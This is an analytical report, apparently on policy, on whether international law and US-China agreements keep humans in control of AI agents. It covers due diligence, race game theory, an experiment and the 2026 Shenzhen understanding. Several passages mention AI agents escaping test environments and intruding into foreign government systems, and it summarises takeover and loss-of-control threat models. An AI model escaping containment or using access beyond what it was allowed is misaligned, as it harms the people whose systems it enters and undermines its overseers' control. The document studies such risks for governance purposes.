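The Corfu Channel rule could cover harms that the 2001 articles miss, because it does not depend on physical damage. Governments disagree about whether it binds them online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts committed with information technology, but presented this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat due diligence in cyberspace as binding law. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to establish a general obligation, and Britain also doubted that such a rule yet existed.

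Scholars are also divided. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law on cyber operations by a group of legal experts, accepts the duty but interprets it narrowly. A state must act against a harmful operation that it knows or should know about, but it has no general duty to take preventive measures. That would require a government to have a rogue agent stopped, but not to regulate how much autonomy the agent was given.

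Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argue in *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021) that the established duties to prevent harm apply to new technologies by default, so nobody has to prove a separate rule for cyberspace. Eric Talbot Jensen and Sean Watts worry in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* (2017) that a victim that cannot identify its attackers might use the duty to justify retaliation against the state whose networks the attack passed through, and so escalate the conflict.

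Coco and Dias have the better argument about principle, since nothing in the Corfu Channel ruling limits it to the sea. Jensen and Watts's worry is also weaker when a developer's records show where an agent came from. But customary law depends on what states accept as law, and the country with the most prominent frontier developers has declined to accept this duty.

### Does loosening oversight breach anything today?

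A state probably does not breach international law merely by letting a company remove human approvals from an AI agent. No treaty in force covers this, so a claim would have to rest on the customary duties to assess risks and notify neighbouring states. Those duties developed around environmental damage, and no court has applied them to an AI agent.

If the government learns that an agent is intruding into another country's systems and leaves it running, even the narrow version of cyber due diligence would support a serious claim. Such a claim would be harder to make about an intrusion that ended before anyone at the company noticed it.

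A government that knows agents keep escaping but imposes no binding rules on their containment falls between these cases. The United States could point to its agencies' voluntary testing and to California's legislation. A critic could reply that the *Alabama* tribunal expected states to strengthen inadequate laws. This reply is plausible, but it depends on whether the United States owes the duty in cyberspace at all.

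It is also unsettled whether a state can breach the duty by staying silent about a risk that never materialises. McIntyre, in *The World Court’s Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, reads Pulp Mills as making notification part of due diligence. ESIL's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* starts from the view that the duties to assess, notify and consult are also independent obligations, but finds the Court's later decisions less clear. If the duties are independent, a developer state could breach them before any harm occurs, at least where they cover the type of risk involved.

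An injured country might still have no court to hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China currently accepts it in general. Even a country that wins may gain little. Argentina proved that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform, but the Court ordered neither compensation nor the removal of the mill that Uruguay had allowed to be built. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) notes that by the time of the ruling, the mill had been producing pulp since November 2007.

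## Does keeping humans in control put a country at a disadvantage?

International courts can do little to a country that lets its AI companies loosen oversight, and its government may worry far more that a rival will loosen oversight first. American politicians often argue that strict limits on AI would hand the lead to China. The usual reply is that no country gains from a system it cannot control, so the United States and China share an interest in oversight. Which argument is stronger depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is and how much oversight slows developers down.

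### How approvals could cost a country the lead

An AI agent that asks for permission has to wait until somebody answers, which can take seconds during the day and hours at night. A country that requires its agents to ask gets less work out of the same computers than a rival that doesn't.

The loss could compound in AI research, because AI systems now help to build their successors. Suppose that research capacity doubles every six months in a country without approvals and every seven months in a rival that requires them. After three years, the first country's capacity has grown 64-fold and the rival's about 35-fold. Nobody knows the real rates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but suggests that the use of coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of such a feedback loop. It also reports the sceptics'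 reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production, which would take time with or without approvals.

Delay can also weaken cyber defence. Canadian officials said after November's breach that AI mainly makes attackers faster, and a defending agent that must wait for an engineer's approval before disconnecting an infected machine gives the attacker more time. In combat, a drone that waits for its operator's decision may lose to one that acts on its own.

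A government could accept these disadvantages if its rival accepted them too. But it cannot easily see how a foreign laboratory or army supervises its AI systems, and it may expect the rival to promise to keep humans in control and then secretly relax that control.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before arguing against it. AGI here means AI that at least matches the most competent people at every cognitive task. Advocates of racing assume that developers can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate the world, that a country's security therefore depends on who controls it first, and that other countries are racing or soon will be.

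The paper also gives a reason that should appeal even to people who worry about safety. To learn how to control very capable AI, researchers may need to study it, and perhaps use it to do some of the research. If so, a country that slows its frontier developers also slows its own work on control. The incidents of 2026 lend this some support, since testing capable agents showed OpenAI and Anthropic how agents escape from tests.

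All of this supports fast development more directly than it supports loose oversight. A country can build larger models as fast as its chips allow while people watch what the models do. The handicap argument counts against oversight only where watching the models or approving their actions slows something down.

### What Trump and Beijing have said

President Donald Trump made this argument in a White House interview on 6 November 2026 (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he called the risks manageable. He said he did not mind guardrails but opposed regulations that would leave the country in "a deep second position" (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also predicted "an unbelievable disadvantage" if China had the technology and America did not (Financial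 Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is too strong. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, though they mostly concern content. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Trump's objection also would not apply to limits that China observed too, so it leaves room for agreements such as the understanding the two governments reached in Shenzhen later in November.

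China's position is less clear. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that he also called for open and inclusive development. He rejected the tone of Amodei's appeal but did not say whether China would slow down.

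Amodei paired his appeal with a call to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, because he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese official could therefore reject the whole proposal without taking a position on pace. Beijing could also make the handicap argument itself. If both countries slow down while one of them keeps its lead and its better chips, the other may see the agreement as a way to hold it back permanently.

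Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, a central assumption of the case for racing is false for now. But a government could start such a project without announcing it.

### Why oversight may be a shared interest

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would let its owner overpower even a nuclear-armed state. If so, a state that lost control of its own system would face something powerful enough to overpower it. Loss of control would also be most likely in the scenario these advocates have in mind, where the first builder gains a decisive lead. That lead requires capabilities to advance too fast for rivals to catch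 up, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Competition shortens that time further.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise says that one state's loss of control of its AI systems endangers every state. A government that believes this should want its rival's systems under human control almost as much as its own.

Katzke and Futerman describe two other dangers. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds. The racing state could avoid that risk only if the rival did not understand the technology, could not detect the project or expected to win anyway. If the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the system might gain enough power to end the democracy they had set out to protect.

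This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a decisive advantage from AI. It is much weaker against a government that expects steady, modest gains, and Katzke and Futerman accept that rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. It also matters little for ordinary products. A coding agent that runs overnight without approval could break something important but could not defeat an army. The shared interest is clearest for the largest grants of autonomy, such as letting AI systems design their successors with nobody checking the work.

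### A game between two states

A simple game shows how both arguments can be correct under different assumptions. Two states each decide whether to keep or loosen oversight of their AI systems. If both keep it, each gets 0. If only one loosens it, that state gains 4 and its rival loses 4. If both loosen it, these effects cancel out. Each loosened system also has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. At most one catastrophe can happen, and it reduces each state's payoff by C.

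If p = 0.1 and C = 12, then when one state loosens alone, each state's expected loss from catastrophe is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. The state that loosened gets 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, and its rival gets −4 − 1.2 = −5.2. When both loosen, the chance that at least one system causes the catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so each state's expected loss is 0.19 × 12 = 2.28. The same steps give the other rows.

| p | C | Loosen alone | Keep oversight while the rival loosens | Both loosen | Best choice for each state |
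|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 2.8 | −5.2 | −2.28 | Loosen, whatever the rival does |
| 0.5 | 12 | −2 | −10 | −9 | Do what the rival does |
| 0.5 | 20 | −6 | −14 | −15 | Keep oversight, whatever the rival does |

When p is 0.1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by loosening human control, whatever the other does, but if both loosen it, each gets −2.28 instead of the 0 it would get if both kept it. This is the situation the handicap argument describes. In it, a promise of restraint is worthless unless a state is punished for breaking it.

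With p at 0.5 and C at 12, neither state wants to loosen oversight first, but each would rather loosen it than be the only one keeping it, so the outcome depends on trust. Under these payoffs, a state should keep oversight if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. If C rises to 20, keeping oversight is best for a state even when its rival has abandoned it, so neither needs a treaty.

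The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose C is 12, and one government believes p is 0.1 while the other believes it is 0.5. The more confident government loosens control. The worried government then expects −10 if it holds back and −9 if it loosens too, so it also loosens, even though it now puts the chance of catastrophe at 75%. Persuading the more optimistic government that the danger is real could therefore encourage restraint as much as any promise.

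But a higher risk does not always favour restraint. With p at 0.9 and C at 20, a state whose rival has loosened gets −22 by holding back and −19.8 by loosening, because catastrophe is already so likely that the state's own caution barely lowers its probability.

The game also leaves out the ordinary benefits of autonomy. Suppose that loosening oversight gains a state an extra 3 through better medicine and faster growth, whatever its rival does. With p at 0.1 and C at 12, each state would get 0.72 if both loosened and 0 if both kept oversight, so an agreement to keep it would leave both worse off. People who want each country to decide for itself can accept the game's framework and still argue that the real values are close to these.

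Nobody can measure p or C, but some researchers have asked experts about related risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, and let them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The survey defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations carried on as they were, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, and a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would. With some practical safeguards, the estimate for competition fell below 10%, but the estimate for dangerous capabilities did not.

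These averages of people's opinions do not give a value for p, the extra risk from one state loosening oversight. A loss of $100 billion would also be small for the United States or China. But Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That figure is compatible with the survey's because extinction is a much rarer event than the one in the survey. A government that worries mainly about extinction and one that worries mainly about very costly accidents could read the same research and believe they are playing different games.

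### Testing the race models

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and a higher safety level slows the team down. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

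A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and each losing team gets 1 minus its enmity towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it no better than a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capability, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between them. Above that level, the other team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. Adding more teams can also raise the danger.

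The model also implies, surprisingly, that teams take more risk when they know how capable their rivals are, because two teams that know they are level have a strong incentive to cut corners. Openness between governments therefore may not always help. But the model covers only openness about capability. It cannot represent a government confirming that its rival is keeping oversight, which might well make that government more cautious.

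The model also assumes that safety only slows development, that each team chooses just once, and that teams cannot make or enforce an agreement. But governments deal with each other for decades and can retaliate. The model is most useful for a final, winner-take-all race, and it probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary commercial competition.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They think that these payoffs understate the dangers of racing. They list five routes to catastrophe:

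- AI systems with goals of their own take over;
- somebody uses an obedient AI system to seize power;
- a rival starts a preventive war;
- successive disruptions wear down society until it collapses;
- people gradually hand over control.

These routes rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who dismisses one still has to address the others. But the argument against racing depends on how likely the routes are, which the list does not show.

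The paper also objects that when a country races, its rivals become more likely to race. It concedes that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but considers that certainty implausible. This argument is persuasive as long as leaders can still influence each other. It is much less persuasive if one government has already publicly committed to winning, as Trump's statements suggest the United States has.

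Katzke and Futerman's conclusion corresponds to the middle row of the table. They describe a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. They propose a system for verifying that nobody is pursuing superintelligence, which they think is feasible because such a project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the economy. That now looks doubtful, because Anthropic does internal work with the same coding agent it sells to customers, and inspectors could not easily tell a superintelligence project from a software company using its own product.

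Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on threats than on trust. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage such projects, much as fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attack. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state gains 2.8 when it alone loosens control, so a threat that reduced its expected payoff by more than 2.8 would remove the incentive to do so.

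Deterrence works only if governments can detect a dangerous project and roughly agree on what counts as one. A mistaken strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of this danger and recommend clear escalation ladders, more transparency about data centres, and building them far from cities. Deterrence could restrain a few extreme projects at most, because no government would bomb a data centre over a company removing an approval step from its coding agent. Below that level, Hendrycks and colleagues themselves encourage states to compete, including by adopting AI-enabled weapons.

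### An experiment with volunteers

Most writing on AI races is theoretical. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated race. They recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of the game's currency.

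Playing Unsafe also raised the winner's risk of losing everything earned in the race. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, with a negligible difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. A person's general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict how often they played Unsafe. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

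The paper's headline findings come from exploratory analysis after those predictions had failed. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the main regressions. The analysis the researchers had planned in advance gave a smaller ratio of about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

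The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore offers reasonable evidence that people play Unsafe in response to an opponent who does, but only weak evidence that fear of losing drives them to play it.

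Volunteers are only a limited stand-in for states. Each player decided alone, within two minutes a round, with only the earnings from a short game at stake. A government has advisers, agencies that disagree, allies and voters, and it can negotiate. Players also saw their opponent's last move and accumulated risk on screen, whereas a government would have to guess at much of what happens in a rival's laboratories.

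The game also leaves out the danger that matters most between countries, which is that one side's recklessness could harm both. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so the only way to suffer from an opponent's recklessness was to lose the race. Two players who both chose Unsafe even earned twice as much per round as two who both chose Safe. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would be more careful if one player's gamble could ruin both, or would give up on caution once the other had gambled.

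The habit of copying an opponent may carry over better, since researchers have often found it in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It can also encourage restraint, because players were more likely to switch to Safe when their opponent had just played it. If leaders behave at all like this, an early and visible act of restraint could be worth more than its direct effect, as rivals might copy it.

### Where oversight costs speed

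The burden of human control varies greatly with the task, so it should not be treated as a single handicap. Requiring a person to approve every step of routine software work takes a lot of time and achieves little. By Anthropic's own figures, its automated classifier stops far more dangerous commands than human approvers do, so a country that insisted on manual approval for such work could lose some safety as well as speed.

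Other kinds of oversight take far less time. Staff can read an agent's records while it works, and a properly sealed test environment does not slow an agent's reasoning. Good oversight can even save time by preventing stoppages like the one at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Suppose a team spends two hours a week on checks, or about 100 hours a year. If the checks prevent one three-week stoppage, or 120 working hours, the team loses less time than a rival that skipped them and had to stop.

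In cyber defence, a government can keep most of the speed of AI agents by requiring human approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Agents could disconnect a computer immediately, because a mistake would cause some inconvenience and an engineer could reconnect it in the morning. A person would still have to approve deleting data or striking back at the suspected attacker. This arrangement would fail only if attackers moved so fast that disconnecting machines was not enough.

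The trade-off is hardest in combat, where a few seconds may decide who survives and nobody can undo a shot. A country that keeps a person involved in each decision could lose engagements to one that does not, and careful design cannot always remove that disadvantage.

With nuclear weapons, delay can be valuable because it gives leaders time to discover that a warning was false. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's argument that in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI system built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. They also acknowledge that AI might be less prone than people to emotion and misperception. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait for a human decision, but a weaker state may fear losing its whole arsenal if it waits. Rendall and colleagues worry that automated launch decisions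 could appeal to these weaker states.

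## What have the United States and China agreed on human control?

The United States and China first agreed on human control of AI in the case of nuclear weapons, where waiting for a human decision can be an advantage. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have since promised to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of AI incidents. American officials say that in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, Trump and Xi also reached a wider understanding on military decisions, but China has not confirmed it in the same terms. None of these commitments is a treaty or requires companies to keep people in control of their AI agents.

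### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments recognised that they needed formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, in which the United States sent technical experts to discuss military uses of AI and China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That is probably only part of the explanation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's science ministry, economic planning commission, and internet and industry regulators also took part in supporting roles. Officials from the National Security Council and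 the State Department, which are not primarily technical bodies, led the American side.

The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs judges that Washington came to discuss AI safety and national security, while Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had earlier climate talks. A government that wants better relations can count the meeting itself as a success, but one that wants to reduce a particular risk needs the other side to agree to something.

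In August 2024, Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. China's statement on the meeting pointed to a second round of intergovernmental dialogue, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) noted, but none took place under Biden. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of how it was staffed.

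In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi went further than their officials had and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the later summits of 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to then. The understanding is narrow. Either military could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise a president who has a few minutes to respond, and a person who decided to use nuclear weapons because of an AI's false alarm would still be acting within it.

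### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a new government dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Expectations for the dialogue were low. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, predicted that a first meeting might settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

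Two people briefed on the plans told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead talks in mid-September, but a White House official said that no such meeting was planned (GDN Online, *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*). Bessent did meet Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, and focused on creating an incident channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, said the Chinese had asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint.

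The visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the clearest commitments so far, because both governments published them. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (fact sheet quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

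China's own list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same wording but uses "AI" instead of "SI". The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when an American official reports what Xi has agreed to.

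Both governments also promised a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and another exchange by November. According to China's list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but it could matter a great deal if an escaped agent got into a military network and the agent's owners had to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

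Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, immediately set a limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige either side to adopt the other's practices.

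### What each side has confirmed about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He ranked the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

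Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the Chinese account from Xinhua, does not mention military decisions. According to the article, Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had made a similar remark about human control in Washington in September, as CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports.

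China's foreign ministry published its account before the White House had issued any (RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026)). The White House apparently still has not published a text of the military understanding. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, asked about it. The closest thing to written American confirmation is a post by a White House social media account that repeats Bessent's sentence from the interview.

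The leaders did issue one text in Shenzhen that day, jointly with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, which is printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three presidents repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration contains nothing on AI, not even the principle that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. This may only mean that Russia was not ready to affirm that principle, or that nobody proposed it for such a short document.

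| Commitment | American confirmation | Chinese confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes |
| Incident channel (September) | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview, repeated in a White House post | None in the published account of the meeting |
| AI in general under human control (November) | Bessent's remarks on what the dialogue would discuss | Xi's appeal in the published account |
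| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's press conference | Only Xi's appeal for more coordination |

Bessent may have reported a real oral agreement that China preferred not to publicise, or he may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into something more specific. Chinese officials do not appear to have contradicted him, and his version is compatible with theirs. But if a dispute arose over a particular weapon, the Americans could not cite any public Chinese statement that covered it.

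### How much "major" and "involved" allow

In one interview, Bessent described the understanding in three ways that permit quite different things. Besides using the two phrases above, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

| What happens | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy for "major military actions" | A human involved when a "major military operation" is launched |
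|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system starts a large offensive by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A general orders the offensive and an AI system picks every target | Forbidden | Disputed | Allowed |
| A drone on patrol attacks one vehicle without asking | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A military agent disconnects its own side's infected computer | Forbidden, if read literally | Allowed | Allowed |

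The strictest version of human control would rule out even harmless automation, so neither military is likely to follow it literally. The loosest version would let a commander give one order and leave the rest of a war to machines. Without an agreed text, each government can choose the version that suits the weapons it already has.

"Major" could refer to the number of people at risk, the size of the force, the kind of weapon or the danger of escalation. A cyberattack that cuts the power to a city could put many people at risk without using any troops. If a thousand drones each attack one vehicle, no single attack is major, but together they could destroy an army.

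"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that a person chooses each target, approves targets that an AI system has chosen, or only watches and can intervene. An officer who has to approve 400 targets in a ten-hour shift has 90 seconds for each. By the end of the shift, the officer's approval may be worth little, as approval was in Anthropic's trial with coding agents. Bessent's wording even implies that the AI system makes the decision and people take some part in it.

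*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Even if the two sides agreed on the terms, inspectors would struggle to establish afterwards whether a person had made a decision.

### When would the incident channel carry a warning?

The published wording does not define an incident. Stan reports that before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. If OpenAI's agents had got into a Chinese health ministry's statistics portal in June instead of Australia's, American officials might have decided that access to aggregate figures was not a security threat and sent no warning. Chinese officials who found the intrusion themselves might have taken it for an American attack on a government system.

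If each government has to warn the other only when it considers an incident dangerous enough, it is most likely to stay silent in cases where a warning would prevent a misunderstanding. It would be safer to require a warning whenever an AI agent enters the other country's government systems without permission, however little it takes. This would produce some trivial warnings, and either government might object to reporting its own companies to a rival. But outsiders could check afterwards whether a government had followed the rule.

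A government can also pass on only what it knows. If a company took as long to notice an intrusion as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach, weeks could pass before anyone in Washington knew there was anything to report through the channel.

Neither government has publicly named an office to run the channel. Bessent leads for the United States, but the Treasury does not command military forces or supervise AI testing, so his staff would have to contact the people who do. The Geneva channel shows that a line tied to particular officials can disappear when they leave. Permanent contact points, like those under the nuclear accident convention, would avoid both problems.

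The commitments also don't set out what should happen after a warning. The receiving country might want technical records that help it find the agent, or proof that the developer has shut the agent down. The sender might want a promise that the other side will not retaliate while engineers investigate. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could also use the channel to blame a runaway agent. The receiver would need evidence to tell an accident from an excuse, and that evidence would be on an American or Chinese company's computers. Berkowitz notes that even the kind of notification each side would give is unclear.

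Despite these gaps, the channel could be useful. Samm Sacks of New America, a US research institute, says a line for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI safety incidents is an important starting point, according to ThePrint. An officer who sees an unexplained intrusion could ask the other side about it. But the channel is for incidents, so it would operate after something had gone wrong. Neither country has agreed to notify the other before loosening oversight.

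### What the military understanding leaves out

Even if both governments kept to the strictest version of the Shenzhen understanding, OpenAI could still test agents without their usual safeguards, and a Chinese company could still publish the weights of a model that anyone can turn into an attack tool. Developers in either country could let AI systems design their successors with nobody reviewing the work. The understanding would not have prevented any of the testing incidents of 2026, none of which involved military decisions.

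Military and civilian AI are also less separate than the understanding suggests. An army may buy a commercial model or a derivative of one. If the developer had automated most of the research behind that model, an officer could approve every strike and still depend on a system whose development few people had followed.

Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control covers civilian agents and research, but it sets no criteria for human control, so almost any developer could claim to comply. The testing practices that Bessent mentioned on 10 November are more relevant to the incidents of 2026, but he spoke of evaluating models before their release. Agents escaped from such evaluations, so the dialogue would also have to cover how companies contain models during testing.

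### A floor of restraint, or words without obligation?

The hopeful reading is that the two governments have moved a long way. The Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons, while the Shenzhen agreement, if Bessent is right, covers every major use of force. Trump had spent the autumn warning that regulation would hand China the lead, and a report by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by KJZZ, describes the joint guardrails as a new move for him. He also has domestic reasons to be sincere, since a series of technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director.

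Informal commitments can also grow. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit, despite its lack of breakthroughs, for setting up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. If each government would keep humans in control as long as the other did, even an unenforceable statement may give each a little more confidence in the other. The statement came in the same week as UN talks on autonomous weapons, where the two countries' positions carry great weight.

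A sceptic would answer that the understanding forbids almost nothing that either leader wanted to do, since no president wants a machine to start a major war. The Pentagon is building up its autonomous forces. Frudd reports that its head, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Trump said of the contest on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the military's use of AI have not passed.

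Trump told the APEC summit, on the day he met Xi, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "bad elements" that need careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) describes what he opposed more broadly, as stringent regulation.

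The speech is consistent with the joint guardrails if Trump objects to global bodies and strict rules but accepts a light arrangement with one rival. Kratsios's warning in September and Washington's request that the G20, a group of major economies, leave AI ungoverned both support this reading. Under this position, Australia and any other country that a runaway agent might reach would have no part in whatever Washington and Beijing agree on.

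A harder test came on 16 November, three days before the meeting, when the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent insisted that competition had nothing to do with the military understanding. In principle he is right, because two countries can compete to make the best chips and still agree not to let software start a war.

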